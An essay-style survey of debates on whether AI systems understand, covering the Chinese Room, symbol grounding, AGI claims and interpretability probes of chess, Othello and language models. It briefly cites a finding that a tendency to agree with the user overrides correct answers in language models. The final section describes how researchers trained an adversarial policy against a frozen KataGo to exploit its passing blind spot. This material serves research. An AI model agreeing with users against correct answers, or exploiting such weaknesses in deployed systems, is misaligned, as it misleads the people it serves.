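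The man in the room also wouldn't know what to point to if someone outside asked him in Chinese to point to a hamburger.

### Dictionaries and octopuses

The robot reply tries to solve this problem by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to actual hamburgers. Searle first observes that people who make this reply give up strong AI, because they concede that symbol manipulation isn't enough without a connection to the world. Then he puts the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach the man now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs. Nobody tells him this, and his work is the same as before, because in Searle's view the camera only gives him more symbols.

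The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that a system that only processes symbols lacks a connection to the world, and in 1990 he named this the symbol grounding problem. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) recount his comparison with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary without knowing any of the language. Each entry explains one unknown symbol with other unknown symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Some symbols have to connect to something outside the language, such as things the learner can see or handle.

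Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it fails because it has never had contact with the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning, however large it becomes. In 2021, Bender and other co-authors described language models as "stochastic parrots" that string together pieces of language according to probability, without reference to meaning.

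The octopus example combines a prediction with a claim about meaning. The prediction is that a system trained only on form will fail when somebody needs real help. This is true of the octopus, which has seen only the chatter of two islanders. A chatbot's training text includes far more, much of it by people who know about bears, and a chatbot can give sensible advice about one. Bender and Koller could still defend their claim about meaning by saying that the advice has meaning only for the people who wrote the training text and the people who read the reply. But then the bear example would no longer support their argument, and they would have to argue, as Searle does, that even perfect answers wouldn't amount to understanding.

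Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Can text supply the missing connection?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the assumption that every word needs a link to a thing. They hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role semantics. People can't see or touch prime numbers or justice, for example, and learn what these words mean mostly from other words.

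Wright illustrates how a model could store such relations by scoring animals on how deadly and how fast they are. If a rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), the distance from the rattlesnake to the scorpion is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 and to the tiger √(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.3, so the rattlesnake is closer in meaning to the scorpion. A language model has thousands of such dimensions. In an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, Wright stresses that nobody tells the model what the words mean, and that it forms a representation of their meanings while learning to predict text.

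Searle objects to this too. In a passage that McCarthy quotes, the man in the room gets bored and decides to interpret the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess. Searle asks which meaning the system has now. If the relations between symbols fit several subjects equally well, they can't determine which subject the symbols are about. This is a serious difficulty for a small set of symbols but less serious for a whole language, because the patterns in thousands of conversations about restaurants wouldn't match the patterns of legal chess games. Enough relations between symbols rule out most wrong interpretations, though perhaps not all.

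Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think that words can refer to things the speaker has never encountered. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano without direct contact with either, because they belong to a community whose use of these names traces back to the galaxy and the man. A language model trains on what this community has written, so its words may refer in the same way.

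Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that language models "circumvent" the grounding problem rather than solve it, by relying on text by people who had already connected the words to the world. They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. In the first, a person consults reliable sources and interprets them, which gives the set P_human. In the second, the person prompts the model and interprets the string of tokens it returns, which gives P_AI. An answer is sound if P_AI ⊆ P_human, meaning that the person could have drawn every claim in it from reliable sources.

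Suppose a question is about Paris, and the sources support the claims that Paris is the capital of France and that the Eiffel Tower stands there. A reply that makes only the first claim is incomplete but sound. A reply that puts the tower in Berlin is unsound, and Floridi and colleagues call this a hallucination. By their definition, a hallucination can be true by luck, and a sound answer can be false if the sources are wrong. They think hallucinations are inevitable because a model with no access to Paris can't check a plausible sentence against the city.

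Their diagram also includes an arrow for direct experience from people to the world, but the model's route has no such arrow. They say the model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. People who talk about Andromeda have at least seen lights in the sky, while a text-only model has no experience to build on. This difference is real, but the diagram can't prove that inherited reference fails, because Floridi and colleagues left out the model's arrow when they drew it. They have to defend that omission separately, which is hardest to do for a model that can see.

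#### Images, tools and feedback

Many chatbots now accept pictures. Wright points out that a user can aim a phone's camera at an apple, ask what it is and get the right answer and a list of desserts. He concludes that such a model would recognize an apple if shown one, which the man in the room would not. Floridi and colleagues answer that a photograph is another representation that people make with their devices. A model that links the word "apple" to a pattern of pixels has linked two representations and still has no connection to an actual apple. They make the same argument about a robot's sensor data.

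This sets a standard that people may not meet. When a person sees an apple, the brain receives only nerve signals, which the eye produces from light. If those signals can connect a person to an apple because apples reliably cause them, it is hard to see why a camera's signals couldn't do the same for a machine. Floridi and colleagues reply that human perception is continuous, involves the whole body and comes with experience. The first two are matters of degree that engineers can improve, and the third is the demand for consciousness again.

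Tools give a model a different kind of contact with the world. van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that writes code and sees it fail, or deletes a file and can no longer open it. These consequences come from the computer the model is acting on, not from other people's descriptions. They think this weakens the octopus argument, but they note that the feedback reaches the model mostly as text, that it changes the model's weights only if developers use it for further training, and that the model has nothing physical at stake. They know of no test of whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the words involved.

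The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, whom Floridi and colleagues discuss, think even feedback from human raters might help, because rewarding a model for getting things right could give its internal states the function of tracking facts about the world. Floridi and colleagues object that any such tracking depends on grounding already in the training text. Even if so, most of what a person knows about Peano also depends on other people.

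#### Meaning as use

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that the meaning of a word lies in how people use it in shared practices. Reto Gubelmann argues that training with human feedback brings language models into such practices by teaching them to follow norms for using words. Floridi and colleagues disagree, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that speaking a language means giving and asking for reasons, making commitments and taking responsibility for them. On this view, a model that outputs a sentence about Paris hasn't committed itself to anything, and the person who uses the sentence is responsible for the claim.

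Fenoglio (2026) generalizes this point in *Asymmetric Communication*. He argues that when people exchange messages with language models, only the people enforce standards of correctness, only they are accountable, and an output counts as a reason or evidence only if they accept it as such. A more capable model wouldn't change this, because he thinks taking part in a language is a matter of standing in a community, not a skill that a test could detect. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine that standing.

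Fenoglio calls the question of whether models understand secondary, and his thesis does little to settle it. A doctor who loses her licence loses the standing to prescribe medicine but keeps her medical knowledge. Similarly, a system could lack any standing in human conversation and still accurately model what people are talking about, or be able to answer new questions about it. The thesis is more relevant to who should be held responsible for a chatbot's mistakes.

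### Deep Blue, Watson and Go

After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Searle applied his argument to games in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. Kasparov, he wrote, was "quite literally, playing chess": he studied the board, planned a strategy and no doubt thought about what victory and defeat would mean. Deep Blue did none of this; it examined 200 million positions per second, scored the final ones on about 8,000 factors, and selected the symbol for the move that led to the best score. Its symbols could just as well have represented baseball plays or dance steps. Searle thought the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers, and that Deep Blue was no more relevant to human psychology than a pocket calculator. Kurzweil protested in a letter to the magazine that he had discussed Deep Blue to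 examine human and machine approaches to chess, not as evidence of superior intelligence.

The review includes a "Chess Room", where a man who has never heard of chess looks up symbols in a book and hands back others. If the book is good enough, he wins while understanding nothing about chess. This could happen in practice. In 1948 Turing wrote about a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could carry out without knowing the game.

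Searle repeated the Chinese Room argument in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. His *Wall Street Journal* article was headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" (quoted by the blogger Brad Warthen in *Just FYI*). Watson's answers were about things in the world, such as kings, rivers and films, so the grounding problem fully applied to it.

The problem is much less pressing in Go. Unlike the word "hamburger", which stands for something outside language, a stone on a Go board doesn't stand for anything outside the game. The rules define everything that matters about it, such as its position, its liberties, and whether the opponent can capture it. Players can use bottle caps instead of stones, or send each other coordinates by post, and they are still playing Go. If the steps of a dance followed the same rules, the dancers would be playing Go too. So it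 doesn't matter that AlphaGo's symbols could also represent a dance.

The same reasoning applies to the octopus. If the two islanders played Go through the cable, their messages would contain the moves themselves, not descriptions of moves made elsewhere, so the octopus would have direct access to the game, though never to the bear. A chatbot that reads game records is in a similar position, at least for words such as "liberty" and "capture". It still depends on other people's text when it describes a game as tense or a player as stubborn.

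Searle's comparison with digestion also fails for Go, because a simulated game has the same moves and winner as a real one, whereas a simulated stomach digests nothing. His remark about the engineers does not fit newer programs well either, since AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules but did not tell it how to score a position.

His main argument still stands, however. The man in the Chess Room doesn't understand chess, even though chess pieces have no more hidden meaning than Go stones do. So the dispute over Go is again about whether the system as a whole understands, and whether the process that picks the moves represents such things as groups and liberties or wins in some other way.

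Winning is AlphaGo's goal in the sense that it explains why the program chooses one move over another, but there is no reason to think that AlphaGo minds losing. People can also play without minding, as when a professional plays an exhibition match for the fee or a father hopes that his daughter beats him. The person who put AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul wasn't playing, because he didn't choose the moves. By this everyday standard, AlphaGo did play. If playing also means entering a contest and having something to lose, then it didn't, and Searle's contrast with Kasparov is fair. Either way, understanding the game doesn't require caring about the result, since a good commentator can follow every move without caring who wins.

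### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that language models already have human-level general intelligence, which they define as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities by human standards. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, so a chess program does not qualify. Depth means strong performance within those domains.

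Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a commentary that weighs evidence of general intelligence at three increasingly demanding levels instead of looking for one decisive test, as people do when they judge each other. The first level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. According to the commentary, the best models have reached the first two. It doesn't require perfection or superintelligence, because people have general intelligence without either, and it treats many familiar features of human thought as inessential.

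Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces this claim to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. That assumption is closer to the view Block attacked than to functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists define a mental state by the causal role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. They could deny that Block's machine is intelligent, because nothing inside it plays the role of reasoning. The commentary's case relies mainly on performance, so a functionalist would also want to know what produces that performance.

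Salvaggio's main objection is that the functionalists' reasoning is circular. Engineers built language models to produce the signs that functionalists accept as evidence of thought, so those signs no longer count as evidence. He would say only that a model behaves as if it knows the law. The difference hardly matters for a task like programming, because code either runs or it doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can program is hard to distinguish from one that can. It matters a great deal for some other tasks. A model can produce consoling words for a lonely person but can't keep them company, and it can write about police brutality but has never felt a blow from a baton.

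The charge of circularity is fair for tests of whether a model sounds human, since developers train models on human text and human ratings. It is much weaker for olympiad problems, because solutions are graded on whether they are correct. Salvaggio also thinks that the prompt and readers' interpretation of the output limit a model's production of new knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the new theorems that language models have proved, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how readers interpret it. His examples of consolation and brutality are more persuasive, but they are about experience and companionship, which the commentary's definition doesn't include.

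In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and language models by their outputs alone, as if both were black boxes. He says we can't explain human behaviour without intelligence, but we can explain the behaviour of language models without it, because engineers designed them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation. In his view, establishing general intelligence in a machine would require finding behaviour that this known mechanism can't fully explain.

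This is close to Searle's point that we would stop crediting a robot with a mind once we knew about its program, and it sets a condition that no machine could meet. Every machine has a mechanism, and a complete description of it would explain all the machine's behaviour. Presumably the brain has a mechanism too, and if neuroscientists ever described it in full, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci can answer that human intelligence isn't in question because the concept comes from it, but then having a mechanism isn't what disqualifies the machine. Besides, "statistical optimisation" describes how a language model got its weights. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out what those weights compute after training.

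## Whether the systems build internal models of their subject

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record, copy and change every activation, but activations, like the weights, have no labels. Much of the work on game programs uses chess instead of Go because conventional chess engines already contain formulas for ideas such as king safety, so researchers can check whether a network has learned something similar.

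### Reading a feature and changing it

A probe is a small program trained to read one feature of the input from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know if a chess network tracks whether a player still has both bishops. They run thousands of positions through the network, label each one, and train the probe to predict the label from one layer's activations, leaving the network unchanged. The probe is usually a weighted sum of the activations. If it predicts the right label for new positions, that layer contains the feature in a form that is easy to read.

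A toy network with two activations, z₁ and z₂, might give (3, 1) and (4, 0) for two positions where the player has both bishops, and (1, 2) and (0, 1) for two where the player doesn't. The difference z₁ − z₂ is 2 and 4 for the first two positions and −1 for the other two, so a positive difference means the player has both bishops.

A successful probe can mislead because the feature may be as easy to read from the board as from the network, or because the probe may be doing the calculation on its own. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training must have made the feature easier to read.

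Even if a network's activations contain information about a feature, that information may be a by-product that the network doesn't use. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations while the network is calculating. They may push the activations in the direction that represents the feature, which is called steering, or replace some of them with activations from a different input, which is called activation patching. If the output changes as it should when that feature changes, the network uses the feature, at least for the inputs tested.

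Interventions have limits too. A very strong intervention can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so its behaviour there may reveal little about how it usually works. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because the network might store the same information elsewhere.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed AlphaZero's network, which had never seen a human game, for chess concepts. They took some concepts from version 8 of Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and wrote 116 more. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and, for most concepts, tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of the network's million-step training.

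For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network, and they improved little until about training step 32,000. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and usually levelled off by the tenth of the network's 20 blocks. At that depth, a simple weighted sum of the network's activations was often enough to determine, for example, whether the player to move was in check or could capture the opponent's queen.

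McGrath and colleagues tried to predict v, AlphaZero's estimate of who would win, using only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They fitted the formula v ≈ tanh(w · d), where d lists the five differences, w gives a weight to each kind of piece, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, and after about 128,000 training steps the weights had settled near the values that human players commonly use, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

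AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. Nearly all of the earliest recorded games begin with the same pawn move, and players came to accept more openings over the centuries. AlphaZero instead started by trying every first move about equally, then narrowed its choice. Separate training runs also ended with different preferences. In a well-known opening called the Ruy Lopez, one run gave 89% of its probability to one reply, while another gave 93% to a different reply. Many experts consider the two replies equally good.

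McGrath and colleagues point out that their method finds correlations, not causes. For example, Stockfish's "imbalance" term scores how well each side's mix of pieces works together. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last shared layer, and it contributed almost nothing when the team used it to predict AlphaZero's estimate, so the information was readable but had no visible role in the evaluation.

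To test whether AlphaZero uses such concepts, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, strengthened them inside the network. They replaced a layer's activations z with

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v,

where v is the direction that represents the concept, α sets how much of the original activations to replace, β sets the strength of the push, and ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The test material was a set of puzzles sorted by strategic theme, with 100 positions for each. When the team strengthened a theme's direction, AlphaZero solved more of that theme's puzzles. The gains were largest for the directions that had done best in earlier accuracy tests. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the concept changed the moves in the expected way.

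### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack. They had no labels for these, so they relied on AlphaZero's search, which prefers one line of play in a position and rejects others. They looked for a direction v that satisfied

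v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ holds the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. Many directions can satisfy this, and the team chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to involve few activations. They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts were likely to be ones learned late in training.

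The team then applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the example positions. The team trained this network on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than activations from human games could, and it removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

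Four of the world's strongest grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
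| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then moved it back to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

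Schut and colleagues tested only four players and call the result a proof of concept. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although grandmasters do this routinely. The method also doesn't describe concepts in words, so the players saw only positions and moves. Turning an engine's internal representations into explanations is a separate problem. Still, one direction inside the network picked out positions with something in common, and strong players seem to have learned what these positions shared well enough to use it in new ones. The players would have had much less to learn if AlphaZero had merely stored good moves for separate positions.

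### Looking ahead inside Leela

The AlphaZero probes also hinted that the network's activations reflect possible future captures as well as the current board. In 12 test positions, the probe's reading of the activations was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen in a sequence of captures.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with search. The researchers switched off the search, so any looking ahead had to happen within the network. Leela's network is a transformer, the design on which language models are built. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can tell which activations belong to which square.

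The team selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. A network that relied only on the look of the current board would have no special need for information about h4 when choosing the first move.

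To test this, the team changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed position into the original and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any square with no special role averaged 0.55, which would cut 50% only to about 37%.

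The team also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

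The interventions and the probe both indicate that Leela's network calculates future moves and uses them. This is a more demanding internal model than a list of features, because it represents what would happen after a move. Jenner and colleagues studied only difficult puzzles and one line of play for each, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several possible lines, though this varies greatly from one position to another.

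### Chess with the pieces shuffled

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. They move as usual, and ideas such as controlling the centre still apply, but memorised openings are useless. Chess960 is therefore a good test of whether a network's concepts are tied to familiar arrangements.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays without search. They report that it plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level, with an Elo rating of 2,750, but Chess960 at closer to amateur level. The team probed the network for six concepts, including knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and control of the centre, training the probes on ordinary positions and testing them on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions.

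Accuracy fell for every concept and every probe type. The best type of probe recognised knight outposts in 84% of ordinary positions and 72% of Chess960 positions, and control of the centre in 77% and 73%. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the drops in the paper's results range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding.

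These results don't support so strong a conclusion. A probe trained on ordinary chess can fail on Chess960 even if the network still represents the concept, because it represents it a little differently there. Training the probes on Chess960 positions would solve this problem. The team tried this, but 240 positions are very few to train on, so the poor results may reflect a lack of data. Even when trained only on ordinary positions, the best type of probe was right between 71% and 77% of the time on shuffled ones, so the concepts were weaker there but still present.

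Lomasov and colleagues also found that the concepts were easiest to read in the early layers, with accuracy of up to about 85%, and hardest in the late ones, where it fell to between 50% and 65%. They describe the late layers as increasingly alien to human thinking. A simpler explanation may be that late layers have to turn information about the board into a choice of move, and once a network has used a concept such as control of the centre, it may no longer need to represent it separately. McGrath and colleagues found something similar in AlphaZero. Its later layers held less readable information about material as training went on, although its estimates depended heavily on material.

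Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, came to a milder conclusion with a similar network of 270 million weights. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far end and becomes another piece, such as a board with three white queens. They tested the network on these positions and on others unlike those in its training data.

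| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90% | 2% | 14% |

Nothing in the program forced the network to choose legal moves, so it had learned how the pieces move and could apply this to unfamiliar boards. It was much worse at finding good moves. The drop from 56% to 23% overstates the problem for starting positions, which usually offer many moves of about equal quality, so matching the first choice is partly luck. The network did fail on the boards crowded with knights. Mészáros and colleagues found that in full games of Chess960 it adapted somewhat but was weaker than engines that search.

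The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest if the question specifies what the network is supposed to understand. A chess-playing network may understand how the pieces move, because that knowledge still holds on unusual boards, while its understanding of strategy depends more on the positions it trained on.

### An Othello board and a map of Manhattan

AlphaZero and Leela receive the board as their input. A system that reads only a list of moves has to work out the position from those moves. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. Researchers trained a language model on sequences of legal moves without giving it a board, and probes could still recover the state of the board from its activations. According to Jenner and colleagues, researchers have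 found similar tracking in models trained on lists of chess moves.

Keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move. Whether a square is legal in Othello depends on which discs are where, and one move can flip discs in several directions at once. There are far too many sequences of moves for a model to store them all, as Block's machine would. The board is a short summary of everything in the earlier moves that still matters, which is the kind of compression Wilkenfeld has in mind.

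In a second experiment, a system made good predictions without a good internal model. Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained it on directions for getting around Manhattan, as he describes in Harvard's *Does AI understand?*. It gave accurate routes 99% of the time. But when the team tried to reconstruct a map from its outputs, they found roads that don't exist, jumps across Central Park and diagonal streets in a part of the city known for its right angles. Vafa says the map after a right turn didn't match the map after a left turn.

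A person with a coherent map would not have this problem. Two drivers heading to the same place who reach the same corner by different streets have the same options from there, and a map represents this because the corner appears on it only once. A set of rules about which turns tend to follow others does not guarantee this consistency. It can work very well on ordinary trips but is likely to fail when a closed street forces a driver onto an unusual route.

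The Othello and Manhattan experiments also used different tests. The Othello probes tested whether the model's activations contained information about the real state of the board, while Vafa's team tested whether all the Manhattan model's outputs were consistent with one possible city. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, for example if it usually represented the driver's current corner correctly but not how the corners connect. Anyone who claims a system has a world model therefore has to say which test it passed.

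### Features inside language models

Language models have a much larger subject than a board or a city, and nobody can list all the features that they might represent. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, combine research on their internal workings with philosophical accounts of understanding. They distinguish three levels:

1. In conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing through one internal feature, usually a direction in its activations.
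2. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects such features into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
3. In principled understanding, it replaces many separate facts with a compact rule that covers them all.

Their main example of the first level comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Researchers there found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that became active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in many languages. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, so it was not simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model had previously answered that it had no physical form, but now the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

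The change in behaviour shows that the feature can control what the model writes about. It is weaker evidence about the feature's role in ordinary conversation, where it never reaches such values. Beckmann and Queloz draw on Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026), who propose that a feature represents something only if it helps to cause the model's behaviour towards that thing and explains why the behaviour succeeds. Forcing the model to talk about the bridge is better evidence for the first condition than for the second. A more informative test would be to switch the feature off and check whether the model starts making mistakes about the bridge.

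Grokking is an example of the third level. For a long time, a network seems only to memorise its training examples, and then it rather suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. In terms of the falling-ball programs, a network that began as LOOK-UP has turned into something like EQUATION. This is direct evidence against the idea that training for prediction can only produce a bigger table.

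Vafa gives a simpler example of a language model that seems to have a good model of the physical world. If someone asks how to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and a patch of grass so that the marble balances on top, a chatbot can give the right order, though the question presumably wasn't in its training data. But he thinks these models of the world often fail on closer inspection. Beckmann and Queloz can accept this, because they think compact rules, stored facts and shallow word statistics exist side by side in the same language model, and that different mechanisms may handle different questions.

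### From an internal model to understanding

Whether a system with a world model understands its subject depends partly on what counts as a world model. Chen and colleagues quote a definition by the cognitive scientists Yildirim and Paul, who require a representation to preserve the structure of what it represents and to affect behaviour. Other researchers use the term more loosely for any system that predicts well, which would include the taxi model. Vafa asks for a stable framework that also works in unfamiliar conditions. If the definition requires all this, little more is needed to show that a system with a world model understands its subject, but most of the difficulty lies in showing that it has one.

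In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested a weaker version of the claim, that a network which calculates the right answer will give it. They ran the activations from each layer of Leela's network through its output stage, as if the network had ended there. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final layer ranked another move first. Using roughly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they counted 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved.

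The look-ahead was still working in the forgotten puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles, and interfering with the relevant activations made the correct first move even less likely. But most of the winning moves were risky, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68% of them, the network played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to prefer safe play. They steered one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its score rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The preference for safety probably helped the network in its training games, but puzzles are chosen to be exceptions.

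A network can represent the right continuation, use that representation, and still play the wrong move, so we can't simply infer understanding from an internal model. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar findings in language models, including a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that found correct answers in the middle layers, which a tendency to agree with the user overrode in the later ones. On an ability-based account, such failures count against understanding. Someone who holds a model-based account can say that the network understood the position but other parts of it interfered. By that reasoning, though, the student who constantly misapplies Newton's law would also understand it.

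Like Leela, people sometimes identify a strong move and then reject it. In the AlphaZero teaching experiment, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one, even though they clearly understood chess. Occasionally rejecting a good move is therefore compatible with a good deal of understanding. Given enough time, Leela's search finds moves that its network alone rejects, so the complete engine can have a better claim to understanding a position than the network does.

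A gap in the internal model is more serious than an override. Leela's network had the right move and could be steered back to it, but the taxi model had no coherent map to be steered to. Many people also have a distorted mental map of their own city and still find their way around. But they can usually correct a mistake once and use the correction on every later trip, whereas a collection of unconnected rules may need the same correction many times.

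This evidence will not persuade someone who thinks that understanding requires more than a model and the ability to use it. Searle could say that an Othello board in the activations is only another set of symbols, though this objection is as weak for Othello as for Go. It is stronger for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because that feature responds only to descriptions and photographs of the bridge.

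For predicting what a system will do, the mixture of mechanisms may matter more than this dispute. A correct answer looks the same whether it came from a compact rule, a stored fact or a habit that happens to fit. Finding a good internal model for one kind of case therefore gives little assurance about rare cases that another mechanism handles. Even KataGo, a very strong Go program, has a blind spot that much weaker players can exploit.

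## Why superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents

The strongest version of KataGo available in 2022 could beat the best human players, but it usually lost to a program that a novice can beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe how they trained that program. Researchers call such a player an adversarial policy because its training rewards it only for beating one particular opponent.

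### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang's team froze KataGo's weights and let only the adversary learn, whereas in self-play both players improve. The adversary's network started from random weights and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its weights, so the method could also work on a program whose owner keeps the weights secret.

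A random player loses every game against a strong one, which gives it little to learn from. The adversary therefore started training against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, the team switched to a later version, and towards the end they also gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first weakness this training uncovered was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The scoring rules KataGo trained on treat every stone left on the board as alive, whereas human players would agree to remove stones that can't survive. Playing without search, KataGo would pass while a few hopeless enemy stones were still inside its territory. The adversary then passed too, and because of those stones the territory didn't count. The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used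 to train KataGo. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

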